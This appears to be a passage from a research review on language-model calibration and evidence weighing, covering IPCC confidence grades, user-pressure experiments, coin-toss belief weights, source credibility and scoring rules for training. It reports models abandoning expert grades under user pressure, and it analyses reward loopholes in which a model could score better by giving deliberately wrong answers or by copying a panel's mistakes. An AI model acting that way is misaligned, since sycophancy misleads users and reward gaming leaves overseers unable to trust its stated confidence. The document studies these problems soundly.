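The 2025 paper describes the rise from 39.7% to 48.7% as a marked improvement. But in the 2023 paper, GPT-3.5 scored 43.4%, and GPT-4 reached 47.0% with four examples. With 300 statements, each score has a standard error of about 2.9 percentage points, so Gemini's lead over GPT-4 may be noise.

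The wording of a finding partly indicates its confidence grade. When the researchers gave o3 all 300 statements at once, it eventually wrote a short program instead of grading them one by one. The program assigned grades based on certain words, such as high confidence for "very likely" and medium for "suggest", and was correct more often than the volunteers. After training on the remaining statements and their grades, RoBERTa-Large, with only 355 million parameters, beat every larger model that had no web search. It probably learned how IPCC authors phrase findings of different grades, and perhaps which topics tend to get which grade. A large model's score of 48.7% may come partly from the same clues.

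Web search made the task much easier. Lacombe and colleagues conclude in their 2025 paper that models are limited more by access to the right evidence than by reasoning ability. However, the IPCC reports are online, with the grade printed in brackets after each finding, so a model that finds the original sentence can copy the grade without assessing any evidence.

### Errors at both ends of the scale

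Both papers report that models overestimate experts' confidence in findings graded low or medium. To measure this, the researchers number the grades from 0 (low) to 3 (very high) and average the model's answers for each group.

| Experts' grade | Low (0) | Medium (1) | High (2) | Very high (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with four examples | 1.06 | 1.41 | 1.88 | 1.98 |
| Non-expert volunteers | 1.46 | 1.50 | 1.89 | 1.88 |

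On average, GPT-4 rates low-confidence findings 1.06 grades too high and very-high-confidence ones 1.02 grades too low. Some error in these directions is unavoidable, because wrong answers can only be too high for findings with the lowest grade and too low for those with the highest. A model that always answered near the middle of the scale, regardless of the finding, would look overconfident at the low end and underconfident at the high end.

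GPT-4's main weakness was poor resolution. Its answers rose by only about 0.32 grades for each one-grade rise in the experts' grades, and it correctly identified only 5 of the 50 low-confidence findings. Averaged over all four grades, it was only 0.08 grades too confident. Cohere's Command-XL was clearly overconfident, with an average error of +0.68 with the same number of examples. In the 2025 paper, the average error was +0.07 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.44 for Meta's Llama 3 70B.

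Even a perfect score would not show that a model's probabilities are calibrated to the truth. The models predict labels that experts assigned, which describe the state of the evidence more than the chance that a finding is true. The IPCC expresses that chance separately, with terms such as "very likely" for 90% to 100%. Scientists can have high confidence that an event is unlikely, or low confidence in a trend that may well exist. The labels can show whether a model distinguishes findings with stronger support from those with weaker support, but they don't convert into probabilities such as 0.6 or 0.9.

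### Longer reasoning

Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and longer reasoning often helps in mathematics. To test whether it also helps models match expert grades, the 2025 paper varied the number of tokens that Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model than Gemini 2.5 Pro, could use for reasoning. Without reasoning, Flash got 41.7% of the climate grades right. Its accuracy peaked at 45.0% with a limit of 64 to 192 tokens, fell to 35.7% at 768, and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576.

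The model also became more confident. Its average grade was 6% above the experts' average without reasoning and 21.3% above it with a reasoning budget of 384 tokens. The researchers suggest that long chains of reasoning introduce spurious or circular arguments. This is plausible, because reasoning can produce more arguments for a finding without adding any new studies of it.

A similar effect appeared on 1,053 substances and exposures that the International Agency for Research on Cancer has sorted into five groups, from carcinogenic to probably not carcinogenic. Accuracy fell from 66.9% to 62.4% as soon as the model reasoned, and was 62.2% with the maximum reasoning budget. The excess in average confidence rose from 15.6% to 35.6% with 320 tokens.

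The cancer result is less likely to be noise because the set is larger. The climate curve is less convincing because the rise from 41.7% to 45.0% is only ten statements, and accuracy returned to its starting level with the longest reasoning. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning consistently impairs calibration, but one model and two sets of grades are too little evidence for that claim. It is safer to conclude that longer reasoning did not reliably recover the experts' judgment.

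### When a user disputes the grade

Koneru, Joe and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, used the same kind of judgment to test whether a model sticks to the experts' view when a user objects. They took 770 claims from the US National Climate Assessments, which also grade confidence, and tested 19 instruction-tuned models with 0.27 to 32 billion parameters. They calculated the probability of each grade from the model's scores for four answer letters, which avoids problems with parsing free text.

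The user always argued for a wrong grade far from the experts' own, insisting on low confidence when the experts had high or very high confidence, and on very high when they had medium or low. In one version, the user claimed that several researchers had said so. The experimenters also varied how much of the assessment the model could read. They started with the claim alone, then added a summary of the evidence, a description of research gaps, and finally the authors' explanation of their confidence.

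| Model | Claim only, no pressure | Claim only, appeal to researchers | With evidence | With research gaps too | With authors' explanation too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.9% | 4.3% | 38.1% | 35.8% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.5% | 7.4% | 26.6% | 29.2% | 56.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.8% | 28.3% | 24.0% | 19.4% | 49.6% |

All columns after the second include the appeal to researchers. The scores in the first column are weak, because 53.9% of the claims are graded "high" and a model that always answered "high" would beat all three. The smallest model, Gemma-3-270M, scored 54.2% both with and without pressure, possibly because it nearly always chose "high".

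The last column is more worrying because the pressured models did little better than a constant answer, or did worse, even with the authors' explanation. That explanation describes the authors' confidence in the standard terms, so it often comes close to stating the answer. Adding research gaps also made some models easier to sway. Gemma-3-12B's accuracy under the same appeal was 26.9% with the claim alone, 16.6% with the evidence and 11.7% with the gaps, then rose to 47.3% with the authors' explanation. Koneru and colleagues suggest that a description of uncertainty leaves more room for the user's interpretation when it is read without the experts' overall judgment.

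Larger models were not always more resistant. With the claim alone, under the appeal to researchers, two mid-sized Gemma models with one and four billion parameters scored 0%, Qwen2.5-32B scored 36%, and Phi-4, which has about 15 billion parameters, scored 44.3%.

Koneru and colleagues also used the ranked probability score, a relative of the Brier score for ordered categories. It adds up squared gaps between cumulative probabilities, so distant errors cost more:

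ranked probability score = Σ over k of [P(grade k or above) − outcome(k)]²,

where outcome(k) is 1 if the experts' grade is k or above and 0 otherwise. The sum covers very high, high and medium. If the experts' grade is high, a model that is certain of medium scores 1 and a model that is certain of low scores 2. Scores worsened under pressure, but this partly follows from the design, because the user always pushed towards one end of the scale.

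A model may change its rating under pressure without changing its estimate of the evidence. Each challenge ended by asking the model to rate the claim "accordingly", which a model trained to follow instructions could take as an order to change its rating. A report that several researchers disagree is also some evidence, though weak, so a small shift would be reasonable. A fall from 52.9% to 4.3% is far larger than an unsupported remark can justify, but it may reflect instruction-following more than a revised estimate.

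### Memorised grades, repeated grades and post-training

A model trained on an IPCC report may reproduce the experts' grades from its training data instead of judging the statements itself. The 2023 paper offers some evidence of this for GPT-3.5. The model's training data ended in September 2021, after the IPCC published its report on physical climate science but before it published those on impacts and on reducing emissions. When the model was given worked examples, its answers rose by 0.44 grades for each one-grade rise in the experts' grades on the first report, and by 0.19 on the other two. Lacombe and colleagues say the difference strongly suggests recall. They add that the reports cover different subjects, and that the training data may have included more about physical climate science in general.

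A model could also learn a grade without having seen the report. Journalists, government agencies and textbooks repeat the IPCC's conclusions, often with a phrase that conveys how certain those conclusions are. If a model matched the frequencies of these phrases, its answers would seem to reflect the strength of the evidence. Similarly, a famous cancer classification may appear in thousands of articles. When an expert grade is repeated this widely, a model that matches frequencies should score well.

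Post-training also makes the climate results harder to interpret. Nearly all the models tested are assistants, which developers can train to agree with scientific bodies, sound cautious or follow a written policy on disputed subjects. An assistant's answers may therefore differ from the corpus frequencies for reasons unrelated to how the base model weighted its sources. Testing the base model and the assistant on the same claims would show how much of the agreement with scientific bodies came from post-training.

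### Claims where counts and expert grades disagree

IPCC reports may contain examples of claims that many texts assert but experts rate as poorly supported. For instance, the IPCC has low confidence in long-term trends in the overall frequency of tropical cyclones. News stories may assert such a trend much more often than this rating warrants, but someone would have to count them to confirm this. Findings that have very high confidence but appear mainly in technical chapters could be examples of well-supported claims that few texts assert.

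One could then fit a simple model to the probabilities a language model gives these claims:

log-odds of the claim = a + b × log-odds of the supporting share + c × expert grade.

The supporting share is the fraction of texts that assert the claim, among those that take a side on it. If the model's probabilities match these shares exactly, b = 1 and a = c = 0. If c is positive, then among claims with equal shares, the model gives higher probabilities to the better-supported ones, which counting texts alone cannot explain.

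This only works if the shares and grades are not too closely related. If their correlation is r, the standard errors of b and c grow by a factor of 1/√(1 − r²). At r = 0.9 the factor is 2.3, so a test needs about five times as many claims for the same precision as when shares and grades are uncorrelated. Adding thousands of ordinary facts, for which popularity and evidence agree, would help much less than adding a few hundred claims for which they disagree.

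To make the counts, researchers need an open corpus and a method like the one in *Diagnosing our datasets*, applied to opposing as well as supporting documents. They should also record which documents copy others. They should take the grades from assessments published after the corpus was collected, and search the corpus for earlier statements of the same grade. Otherwise, c could be positive just because the model memorized the experts' conclusion.

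Finally, the prompts should include neutral statements as well as questions about whether a claim is true, because a question may lead the model to continue like a fact-checker. If c is positive only after such questions, the model has learned what careful sources say and when to imitate them. If c is also positive in neutral contexts, in a base model not trained on the grades, that would suggest much more strongly that training on conflicting sources had made the model sensitive to the strength of the evidence.

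## Evidence and source labels given in the prompt

A model can give a disputed claim a poor probability because it never learned the evidence in training, or because it learned the evidence but weighs it badly. Researchers can separate these two causes by putting all the evidence in the prompt, where they control how much evidence there is and how its sources are described.

### Equal predictions from unequal evidence

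Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, used coin tosses, for which the ideal answer is easy to calculate. If every possible bias of a coin is equally likely at the start, then after k heads in n tosses the probability of heads on the next toss is

p = (k + 1) / (n + 2).

One head in two tosses gives a predicted probability of heads of 0.5, and so do twenty heads in forty. If sixteen more tosses give twelve heads, the first prediction should rise to 14/20, or 0.70, but the second only to 33/58, or about 0.57. Someone who sees only the original 0.5 cannot tell which change to expect.

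The researchers call the current prediction a belief's content. Its belief weight is the number of new observations that the prediction is worth when the model revises it. To measure this, they vary the share π of heads in the old evidence, add m new tosses with a share κ of heads, and fit

new prediction = c + aπ + Sκ.

The quantity a measures how much the old evidence still counts, and S measures how much the new evidence counts. The belief weight is m × a / S. For an ideal observer with 64 old tosses and m = 16 new ones, a is 64/82 and S is 16/82, so the weight is 64. A model that pulls all its answers halfway towards 0.5 would halve both a and S, leaving the weight unchanged.

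The prompts present evidence in several forms. A record lists every toss in order, and a summary gives only the numbers of heads and tails. A told rate is a source's report of the probability of heads. An instruction tells the model to assume a probability. An ideal observer should give equal weight to a record and a summary of the same tosses, because they are the same evidence.

### What 64 tosses are worth

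Li and colleagues tested nine open-weight models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, first without letting them reason before answering. They asked for either the expected number of heads in the next hundred tosses or the probability of heads on the next toss, and both answers should imply the same probability. In a selection of the larger models, 64 tosses had the effect of 20 to 53 tosses when presented as a record and 9 to 151 when presented as a summary. Every value should have been 64.

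| Model | Record, expected count | Summary, expected count | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

The three largest models give records and summaries about equal weight when the question is about the next toss, but that weight is at most half what it should be, so they change their answers too much when new tosses arrive. On the other question, they again weight the two forms differently, though not all in the same direction. On average, the weights were off by a factor of 2.1 in the models up to 32 billion parameters and 2.5 in the three largest.

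Li and colleagues also made a simpler comparison that needs no regression. They chose records and summaries of 64 tosses that gave a model next-toss estimates within 0.02 of each other, then added the same sixteen tosses to both. In Qwen3-8B, the estimate was higher after mostly heads than after mostly tails, by 0.12 for records and 0.26 for summaries. An ideal observer's estimates would differ by about 0.10. In four of the six models that the researchers ran on their own hardware, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far for summaries as for records. Qwen3-32B showed no difference, and in Qwen3.8-27B the estimate moved 2.5 times as far for records, so no single correction factor could fix the errors in all the models.

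The number of tosses reported in a summary had little effect on the three smallest models. When the stated number rose from 8 to 64, the belief weight changed by a factor of between 0.7 and 3.5 instead of eight. Llama-3.1-8B's text probabilities and stated estimates also responded differently to the same evidence. When the share of heads in a record of 64 tosses rose by ten points, its probability of writing heads next rose by 7.4 points, but its estimate of the expected count rose by only 0.2. When the prompt stated the rate of heads directly, the estimate moved almost one for one with that rate, and the text probability hardly moved. Measuring only one of the two would therefore suggest that some of the evidence had no effect on the model.

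Layout also affected how strongly Llama-3.1-8B's text probability responded to new tosses. It did not respond when sixteen new tosses continued the record on the same line, but it responded almost twice as strongly as it should have when they appeared on a new line with a heading.

These results come from one artificial task, and even the researchers found the pattern hard to predict. Before running the larger local models, they wrote down seven predictions based on the smaller ones, which gave 21 checks across three models. Eight checks succeeded, six failed and seven could not be evaluated.

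### Writing the counts down

Li and colleagues propose that these models keep an answer but no separate tally of the evidence behind it, and must attend to the text again to recover the weight of that evidence each time they answer. To test this, they prevented every position after a 64-toss record from attending to the first 48 tosses. Llama-3.1-8B had already processed the last 16 tosses while able to attend to the earlier ones, so a stored tally could have survived. However, the belief weight fell from 14.4 observations to 4.2.

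They also installed a belief without any text behind it by adding a vector to the model's internal state, a method called steering. In the two eight-billion-parameter models, this reproduced the prediction that a real record would give. After sixteen new tosses, however, at most 12% and 24% of the installed difference remained, compared with 42% and 43% for real records. A passage of the same length about a town library left the installed belief intact, so the loss came from the new tosses rather than the added length. Qwen3.8-27B kept the installed belief at least as well as one from a real record. Most of its layers carry information forward differently from those of an ordinary transformer, but the researchers cannot say whether this is the reason.

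Reasoning before answering nearly removed the problem. Li and colleagues tested this on the next-toss question in Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.5-122B, and also on the expected-count question in Qwen3.8-27B. With reasoning, the models treated 64 tosses in either form as equivalent to 58 to 67. In nearly all of their reasoning texts, they wrote out the old counts, added the new ones and calculated a proportion. They still made mistakes when they had to count a long record themselves, and then usually answered from the wrong count. Qwen3.8-27B did so in 179 of the 183 cases where a miscount changed the answer.

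Some commercial models weigh this evidence well, at least judging by their replies. With reasoning switched off, Google's Gemini 4 Argon gave 64 tosses a weight of 58 to 64, whether they were presented as records or summaries. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol gave records 67 to 72 but summaries only 39 to 49. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, whose reasoning cannot be switched off, gave both 66. Poor weighing is therefore not inevitable in language models, but coin tosses are about the easiest evidence to weigh, since they are independent and count equally.

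### Who says it and how often

Schuster and colleagues tested how the kind of source affects a model's answer when two sources in the prompt contradict each other. They used 7,440 pairs of tables about invented people, organisations and products. The tables in each pair differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and both versions were equally plausible. Each of 13 open-weight models had to choose between the two versions. The researchers compared the probability of each answer with and without source names, so a model's prior preference for one version cancels out.

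The sources were also invented, so the reputation of any particular newspaper could not affect the result. Overall, the models ranked government agencies first, newspapers second, and named individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. All 13 tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers. Academic titles had only a weak effect.

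This ranking is plausible, but it did not hold when the less credible claim appeared twice. The researchers tested a government agency's table against social media posts in three arrangements.

| Support for the social media claim | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with their own table | 33.9 points |
| One user, with the same table shown twice | 30.0 points |
| Two users named above a single table | 6.2 points |

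In the first two arrangements, every model switched to the social media claim. In the third, they still preferred the government's claim. A second user who agrees independently adds some evidence, but a second copy of one user's table adds none. The models responded strongly to the copy and weakly to the additional user, which is almost the reverse of what a careful reader would do. The eighty posts in the earlier example raise the same problem, but here the prompt showed that both tables had the same author.

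Warning the model that repetition should not affect its choice helped, but usually did not restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues then fine-tuned the four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to give the same probabilities whether or not a table appeared twice. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this reduced the effect of repeating an unattributed claim that conflicted with a government source by 79%, while keeping 72.5% of the model's original preference for the government. The improvement carried over to kinds of source not used in the fine-tuning. However, the whole experiment uses forced choices without reasoning and tests only exact copies, which are much easier to recognise than a rumour that many people have reworded.

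*The SMeL Test* (Synthetic Media Literacy) uses longer documents and includes reasoning models. Its researchers had GPT-4o write about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of sources ranging from Encyclopaedia Britannica to fan fiction, and they labelled each document with a web address. The prompts told the models to ignore untrustworthy sources.

Performance depended heavily on the task. When a piece of fan fiction contradicted a Britannica article, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 failed to give Britannica's figure in 2.8% of cases, compared with 24.3% for GPT-4o. When o3 wrote a factual summary from the same kind of pair, it included material from the fan fiction in 48.7% of cases. When fan fiction was the only source with an answer, o3 repeated it 99.8% of the time instead of declining to answer. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on this last task but failed in 71%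 of cases.

When asked directly, all the models could identify the more trustworthy sources, so the failure lies in applying that judgement. In one reasoning text, Gemini wrote that fan fiction is not a factual source, then included a grant programme that only the fan fiction mentioned. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. The single-source task also partly measures obedience, because only a refusal counts as correct. An unreliable report can still be weak evidence, and a tentative answer that named its source might serve a user better than no answer.

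### Advisers with a declared accuracy

A source's name does not show how reliable the source is, but a prompt can state its reliability as a number. Researchers can then calculate how much the model's probability should change.

Some of the rates stated in the coin experiments' prompts come from a source whose earlier reports were accurate 95% of the time, and others come from a source that was accurate 55% of the time. If the more accurate source puts the probability of heads at 0.75, and a wrong report tells us nothing about the coin, the prediction should start at about 0.74. If only four of the next sixteen tosses are heads, the probability that the source was right falls to about 1%, and the prediction falls to 0.28. A good predictor therefore gives less weight to a doubtful source from the start, and stops relying on even a good one when the evidence clearly contradicts it.

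Of the six local models, only Qwen3-32B showed both behaviours when asked for the expected count. After sixteen tosses, the more accurate source kept 83% of its influence and the less accurate one kept 45%. Llama-3.1-8B repeated the rate it had been told regardless of the tosses, but revised it when asked about the next toss instead. With reasoning, models still differed in how they treated a source. Qwen3-32B most often calculated the probability that the source was right, as in the example above, while Qwen3.8-27B most often ignored the source once it had new tosses.

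Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, tested the full range of declared accuracy on multiple-choice questions with four options. A predictor that is right with probability r names the correct answer with that probability and each wrong answer with probability (1 − r)/3. When it recommends an option, Bayes' rule changes the log-odds of that option by

log [r / ((1 − r)/3)] = log [3r / (1 − r)].

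The change is zero at r = 0.25, where the predictor does no better than chance. Below that, the recommendation counts against the option. At r = 0 it rules the option out, because the predictor is never right.

The researchers tested two small reasoning models, Qwen3.5-2B and Gemma 4 E2B, with hints that recommended an option and had a declared accuracy. They used nine declared accuracies from 0% to 100%, sampled 200 reasoned answers to each question with a hint, and compared these with the model's answers without the hint. On average, both models moved towards the recommended option at every declared accuracy, including 25% and 0%. Raising the declared accuracy from 5% to 95% increased the log-odds of the recommended option by only 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma, while the increase under Bayes' rule would be 5.89.

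When a professor said that a certain option was not the answer, its log-odds fell by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma, so both models were able to move away from an option. But they apparently failed to work out that a recommendation from someone who is always wrong also means that the option is not the answer. Even a recommendation from an adviser described in the prompt as a malicious actor trying to mislead the model raised an option's log-odds by about 0.44, enough to take it from 25% to 34%. A suggestion from the user's dog raised them by at least 2, which would take the same option to about 71%.

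Guo and colleagues chose small models so that they could draw hundreds of samples per question, and larger models might handle these descriptions much better. Both models reasoned before every answer, so the results show that reasoning does not always fix the problem.

Post-training may encourage this behaviour. Guo and colleagues trained a small transformer on artificial questions with hints from two sources, one informative and one worthless. The model first learned to ignore the worthless source. When they then rewarded it for choosing the suggested answer regardless of its source, it began to follow the worthless source too, although it still followed the informative one more. If human raters reward assistants for agreeing with users, post-training could similarly weaken a distinction between sources that a base model had learned, but this experiment doesn't show that this happened to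 Qwen or Gemma.

### Evidence that confirms, conflicts or does both

In early work, Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022) found that contradictions among a question-answering model's sources changed its confidence only marginally.

Kim and colleagues tested this again on GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o, using questions that come with a correct supporting explanation. The conflicting version replaces each sentence of the explanation with one that contradicts it. The contradictory version keeps the whole explanation and adds about half as many negated sentences. The next table gives average stated confidence, followed by accuracy.

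| Questions and model | No evidence | Correct evidence | Conflicting evidence | Both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science, GPT-3.5 | 85%, 67% | 94%, 84% | 83%, 57% | 95%, 85% |
| Science, GPT-4o | 93%, 73% | 99%, 92% | 88%, 68% | 98%, 91% |
| Mathematics, GPT-3.5 | 74%, 8% | 100%, 95% | 93%, 2% | 95%, 78% |
| Mathematics, GPT-4o | 92%, 24% | 99%, 97% | 88%, 17% | 96%, 96% |

Correct evidence raised confidence and accuracy. False evidence lowered confidence only slightly on the science questions, and it raised GPT-3.5's confidence on the mathematics problems from 74% to 93% while its accuracy fell to 2%. When true and false sentences appeared together, confidence was nearly as high as with true sentences alone. In most cases accuracy was also nearly as high, so the models could evidently identify which sentences to use, and their high confidence was partly justified.

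Kim and colleagues conclude that the models follow Bayesian norms for confirming evidence but not consistently for conflicting evidence. The conclusion about conflicting evidence is weaker than it looks, because they measured each model's confidence in whatever answer it gave, and false evidence can change that answer. A reader who accepts a false explanation should become more confident in the wrong answer it supports. Testing whether evidence against a claim lowers its probability requires measuring the probability of that same claim before and after the evidence is given.

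Researchers also varied the quality of the evidence for science questions. Attributing an explanation to a reputable authority instead of an anonymous post raised stated confidence, as did more recent or more detailed findings. But stronger evidence did not always improve accuracy or calibration.

### A prior for the source

All these tests depend on an assumption about how often each source is right. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, argue that developers can't avoid making one by choosing a rule such as "trust the retrieved document" or "trust the model's memory". They consider a model whose training gives a different answer from a document in the prompt. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that the document rather than the memory is right are again the sum of a prior and an evidence term. The prior depends on how often documents are right in the model's setting. The evidence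 term covers anything that distinguishes cases where the document is right from cases where the memory is right.

Suppose that a system gains a point for a correct answer, loses one for a wrong answer and gets nothing for declining to answer. If a share π of the documents are right, the average score of any fixed rule is

score(π) = π × score on right documents + (1 − π) × score on wrong documents.

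The score of a rule that always follows the document rises linearly with π, the share of documents that are right. It is 0.8 when 90% of documents are right and −0.4 when 30% are. A system that knows π can switch between following the document, using its memory and declining to answer, so it never does worse than any fixed rule and usually does better.

Pham Van and Tran paired the same questions with correct, incomplete, false or competing entries from a database. None of the thirteen existing methods they tested did well on both correct and false entries. With Qwen3.5-35B, methods that relied on the document or had no explicit rule for choosing scored 64 to 72 out of 100 on correct entries, but −57 to −74 on false ones.

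Measuring how strongly the document and the model's memory disagree doesn't solve the problem either, because a disagreement shows that at least one of them is wrong but not which one. AdaCAD gives the document more influence the more it changes the model's predictions. On false entries, its average weight for the document was nearly the same whether the model could answer correctly from memory (0.375) or not (0.367).

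Their own system estimates how reliable the model's remembered facts are and lets the user set π. It beat every other method at each mixture of correct and false entries they tried, but in that comparison they set π to its true value, which a real user would have to estimate. The advantage also disappeared where the model lacked the relevant knowledge, as the theory predicts. The argument still applies to the earlier example of posts and reviews, where the 55% and 90% accuracies largely determined the result. Nobody could have worked out those accuracies from the number of posts or from how much the posts disagreed with the reviews.

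### How far this bears on training

A model can attend to every toss or table in its prompt when it answers, but its training texts affect the answer only through changes to its parameters. Prompt experiments therefore don't show how much evidence those parameters store or how training combined it. A model that weighs documents badly in a prompt might still have learned during training to rely more on some sources, as in the experiments with random tags. Good performance in a prompt may not carry over to answers from memory either. Reasoning helped with the coins because the models could write down the counts, but a model usually has no record of how many training sources asserted a claim or which of them copied from others.

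The idea of belief weight also applies to language models. A model might give two claims a probability of 0.8, one because 80 of 100 independent studies support it and the other because 80 of 100 posts repeat a single rumour. If the prompt adds one contrary study, the first probability should hardly change and the second should fall a lot. A reliability diagram doesn't show this difference because it puts both claims in the same bin. Slocum and colleagues tested something related when they used arguments against planted claims, but they didn't measure how much evidence it took to change the model's probabilities.

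Li and colleagues suggest fine-tuning two copies of a model to the same prediction, one on examples that resemble evidence and the other directly on the target probability, and then showing both the same contrary observations. For disputed claims, researchers could also hold the share of supporting texts fixed while varying how many independent sources those texts draw on. If the model's probabilities changed less for claims with more independent sources, given the same new evidence, the model would have stored something about the evidence that its original probabilities didn't reveal.

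## Training a model to state calibrated confidence

A base model's probabilities are a by-product of predicting text. In post-training, developers can reward a model directly for the probabilities it states, if they have claims they can check. The most common kinds of post-training don't do this, and they often leave the model's probabilities less well calibrated than before.

### What rewards for correct answers do

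OpenAI published the best-known early result in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On part of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, the base model's probabilities almost matched how often its answers were right, with an expected calibration error of 0.007. After post-training, the error rose to 0.074. OpenAI measured the probabilities of the answer letters, not confidence written out in words, and GPT-4 is several generations old, so the result is a weak guide to how well calibrated current assistants' stated confidence is.

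Reinforcement learning can produce this kind of loss. In the version common for mathematics and programming, the model writes an answer, and a program checks it and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes rewarded answers more probable. Suppose answer A has a 60% chance of being right and answer B has 40%. A calibrated model that gives the answers with those probabilities receives an average reward of 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. If it always answers A, it receives 0.60. Training therefore pushes the probability of A towards 1, which makes the model more accurate but overconfident, since A is still right only 60% of the time. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) notes that training for average reward can leave a model with much of its probability on single outputs.

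A reward based only on correctness doesn't depend on the confidence a model states, so an answer earns the same with "I am 60% sure" as with "I am certain". A guess with a small chance of being right also earns more on average than "I don't know". *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports that such rewards often degrade calibration and make models give incorrect answers more often.

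Current assistants can give useful information about their own reliability. In Meyer and colleagues' trivia tests, the stated confidence of two recent assistants was a good guide to which of their answers were right, though those questions had settled answers.

### Why a squared penalty favours honest probabilities

Suppose a model states probability p for a claim. Let x be 1 if the claim turns out true and 0 if it doesn't, and let the reward be 1 − (p − x)², which is one minus the claim's Brier score. If the true chance of the outcome is q, the expected reward is

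q × [1 − (1 − p)²] + (1 − q) × [1 − p²] = 1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)².

The model's stated probability affects only the last term, which is zero when p = q and negative otherwise. Stating any probability other than the true one therefore lowers the expected score by the square of the difference. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper.

Other penalties for being wrong do not necessarily reward a model most for stating the true chance. The reward 1 − |p − x| looks similar, but its expected value is 1 − q + p(2q − 1), which rises with the stated confidence p whenever the true chance q is above 0.5. The two rewards compare as follows when the true chance is 0.70.

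| Stated probability | Expected 1 − (p − x)² | Expected 1 − \|p − x\| |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The squared penalty is lowest on average when the model states its true chance of being right, 0.70, while the absolute penalty would teach it to claim certainty. The table also shows that overstating the chance by 20 points raises the average squared penalty by only 0.04, so training might leave errors of that size in place, particularly if the rewards are noisy.

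When a model has to produce the answer as well as the probability, Damani and colleagues add the two goals together. Their reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared gap between the stated confidence and that result. If the answer has a chance c of being correct, the expected reward is

c − [(p − c)² + c(1 − c)] = c² − (p − c)².

If an answer has probability c of being correct, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence p equal to c. The expected reward is then c², which is higher for answers more likely to be correct, so the reward does not favor giving up accuracy for calibration. Damani and colleagues report that ordinary reinforcement learning hurt calibration, while their method improved both calibration and accuracy. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the same combination of correctness and Brier score, but also uses the model's stated confidence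 in its reasoning.

The logarithm of the probability, which next-token training uses, is also a strictly proper score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that it fits badly here because its penalty has no upper limit, so a model could avoid large penalties by giving deliberately wrong answers and stating almost no confidence in them. With natural logarithms, an honest answer with an even chance of being right scores 0.50 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, whereas a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence scores 0. The wrong answer scores higher whenever the honest one has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

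According to the guide, the limit on the Brier penalty closes this loophole. That is true for the reward as Damani and colleagues define it, but it also depends on the penalty's weight. If a developer doubled that weight, an honest answer would earn 2c² − c, which is negative for any c below one half, and the deliberately wrong answer would again score higher.

### Labels from a fallible panel

All of this assumes that x records whether the claim is true. For disputed claims, developers usually have only someone's verdict.

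Suppose a panel of experts labels the training claims and errs on 10% of them at random. For a claim that is certain to be true, the panel still says "true" only 90% of the time. A model that states 1.00 earns an average of 0.90, and one that states 0.90 earns 0.91. The best answer is therefore 0.90, even if the model has conclusive evidence. In general, if a claim has a true chance q, the best answer is

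0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.8q,

which never goes below 0.10 or above 0.90. This is a mild distortion, and anyone who knows the panel's error rate can reverse it by subtracting 0.1 and dividing by 0.8.

Errors that follow a pattern are much worse. A panel might reject 100 of 1,000 true claims because its members share a misconception. If the model can recognise the topic of the misconception, its best policy is to state a probability of 0 for those 100 claims and 1 for the other 900. This scores a perfect average of 1.00, compared with 0.90 for a model that correctly gives every claim a probability of 1. The scoring rule is working properly, but it trains the model to predict the panel's verdicts, so more training only makes the model better at reproducing the panel's mistakes.

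Training a model to match a panel's judgments is frequency matching with a much better-informed set of writers. It may still be a large improvement, since a panel that is right about 90% of claims provides better training data than a corpus in which most texts repeat a rumour. But to train a model to judge disputed claims better than the panel does, developers need labels that don't depend on the panel's opinion, such as the results of later experiments.

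### Hypotheses with known experimental results

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) introduces EDB-Bio, a benchmark with labels of this kind. It has 32,000 training episodes and 2,000 test episodes in each of three areas of biology. The hypotheses concern whether a drug raises or lowers a gene's activity in a cancer cell line, whether a cancer cell line depends on a particular gene, and whether a genetic variant shifts a human trait in a given direction.

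For each hypothesis, the researchers held back the experiment that tested it directly. The model receives up to 16 results from related experiments, such as those on similar drugs or other cell lines, and states the probability that the hidden experiment supports the hypothesis. Biologists ranked the types of evidence by relevance, and the pools of evidence range from closely related measurements to unrelated controls. The researchers chose the hypotheses so that half in each area are supported, which means a model that always answers 0.50 would have a Brier score of 0.25.

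The labels still depend on a convention, even though no panel judges each hypothesis. A drug counts as raising a gene's activity only if the measured change exceeds a fixed size and passes a significance test. A real but smaller effect therefore counts as unsupported, so the model learns to predict the result of the measurement, which can differ from the biological truth.

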